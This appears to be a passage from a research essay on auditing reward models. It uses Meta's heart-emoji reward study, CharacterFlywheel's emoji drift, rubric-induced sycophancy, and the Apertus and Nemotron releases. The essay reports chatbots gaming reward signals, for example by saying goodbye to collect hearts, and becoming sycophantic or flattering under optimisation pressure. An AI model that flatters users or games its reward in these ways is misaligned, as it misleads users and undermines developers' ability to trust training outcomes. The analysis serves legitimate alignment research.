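Meta has published something close to the matched comparison that both OpenAI accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would react to a reply with a heart emoji. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, and only the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

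| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The two policies trained for hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Average reply length changed by no more than 2%, so longer replies did not cause the shift in tone. Both policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the heavier weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one case answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes.

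Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the reward model's training data. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. This evidence links users' choices to a deployed policy through a reward model, with a baseline for comparison, but it has two gaps. The researchers measured the preference for "bye" in the data, not in the reward model's scores. Each reward model also had its own set of prompts, so raising the weight on hearts may have changed which prompts the policy learned from.

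This is strong evidence that a reward model can make a deployed chatbot warmer, but we can infer little from it about open reward models, which are trained on different preference data. The Skywork model that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited penalises exclamation marks, so training a policy against it would not reward the same kind of cheerfulness.

### Emoji and conversation history

Auditing the reward model behind Meta's social chatbots would probably be misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To reduce the number of emoji, the researchers removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per reply over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

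The researchers attribute the increase to the training prompts, which contained earlier turns of real conversations. Policies tend to copy the style of those turns, and training can amplify the copying. If so, an auditor would find no preference for emoji in the reward model and wrongly predict no change.

Another possible explanation is that, after the emoji were removed, the reward model still scored the cheerful wording that often accompanies them. The planted keyword spread in a similar way. An otherwise identical run with emoji also removed from the earlier turns would show how much the conversation history contributes.

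Nie and colleagues also chose not to use thumbs-up predictions directly as a reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and they compare this to the GPT-4o problem. The models had shown other signs of too much optimisation pressure. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and one of the two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9%.

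The project also kept one of the few public records of moral commentary in a deployed chatbot. A language model classified about 25% of the first version's replies as preachy, compared with under 18% of the fifteenth's. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Meta changed the training data, reward models and training algorithm during this period, so these trends can't be attributed to any one change.

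### Rubrics, charters and preference pairs

Some chatbots have no separate reward model to audit. The developer may instead have a language model grade responses against a written rubric and use the grades as the reward. A rubric is in principle easier to inspect than a network's weights, but its effect on persona can be hard to guess from the wording.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They started from about 3,600 values and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against the judge's grades. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values.

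The runs were paired, so the rubric probably caused the difference. The difference is modest, though, given that the researchers had looked for values that would produce it. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. An auditor who knows the rubric should still have the judge grade pairs of replies, because a rubric that asks for empathy may or may not reward agreement.

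Human choices aren't a simple explanation for sycophancy either. The same study graded about 42,000 examples from three collections of human preferences. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, the figures were 16% and 14%. When people preferred agreement, it was often appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

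Other developers train on written principles without producing a score. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the second generation of a Swiss family of open language models. In the last training stage of the 8-billion-parameter model, a judge reads each reply together with a charter of principles and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The model then learns from the advice. The 70-billion-parameter model is released after DPO, without this stage.

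An auditor can still study these methods, but has to examine the charter, the judge's comments or, for DPO, the preference pairs. If a reward model helped choose those pairs, its preferences could reach the policy through the data. The references to goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arose in a similar way.

### Policies with a known reward model

For most commercial chatbots, an audit of an open reward model can only suggest a mechanism. For example, the Fein audit found that several open reward models penalise hedging, so a similar penalty might help explain why a commercial chatbot sounds overconfident. Testing that idea would require the company's reward signals, the weight given to each, and the model's earlier training data. A claim about a particular policy needs documentation that its developers trained it with the audited reward model.

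*Apertus* (2025) documents how a reward model was used to train the first generation of Apertus. The developers scored replies to uncontroversial prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the policy on those scores with an algorithm called QRPO. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched the same reward model for biases, and Fein and colleagues tested it for hedging. Both the reward model and the policy trained with it are publicly available to download.

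Based on the earlier audits, Apertus should use more lists in its replies to how-to questions after this stage of training, and fewer emoji in its replies overall. It may also hedge less, but this is less certain because when Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama policy against the same reward model, the policy's stated confidence did not rise.

These predictions apply only to part of the policy's behaviour. The Skywork scores covered uncontroversial topics, so they are a poor basis for claims about moral commentary on abortion or war. The policy also learned offline, from a fixed collection of replies instead of new ones it wrote during training, so the relevant reward gap is the one in that collection. An auditor should score those replies if possible. A before-and-after comparison would still need a matched run, such as one that repeats the stage with the preference for lists edited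 out of the reward model.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists the files NVIDIA has made available to download, including the trained policy, its base model, the reward model used for RLHF, and data from later training. The reward model is generative, so it writes out a judgement instead of producing only a number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers a smaller model in the same family, describes training this kind of reward model on synthetic safety examples and human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena.

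With these files, an auditor can test the actual reward model and look for its preferences in the policy. However, supervised fine-tuning came between the released base model and RLHF, so any difference between the base model and the final policy could come from either stage. Repeating the training with an edited reward model would separate their effects, but Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters. The experiment would take much less compute on the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus.
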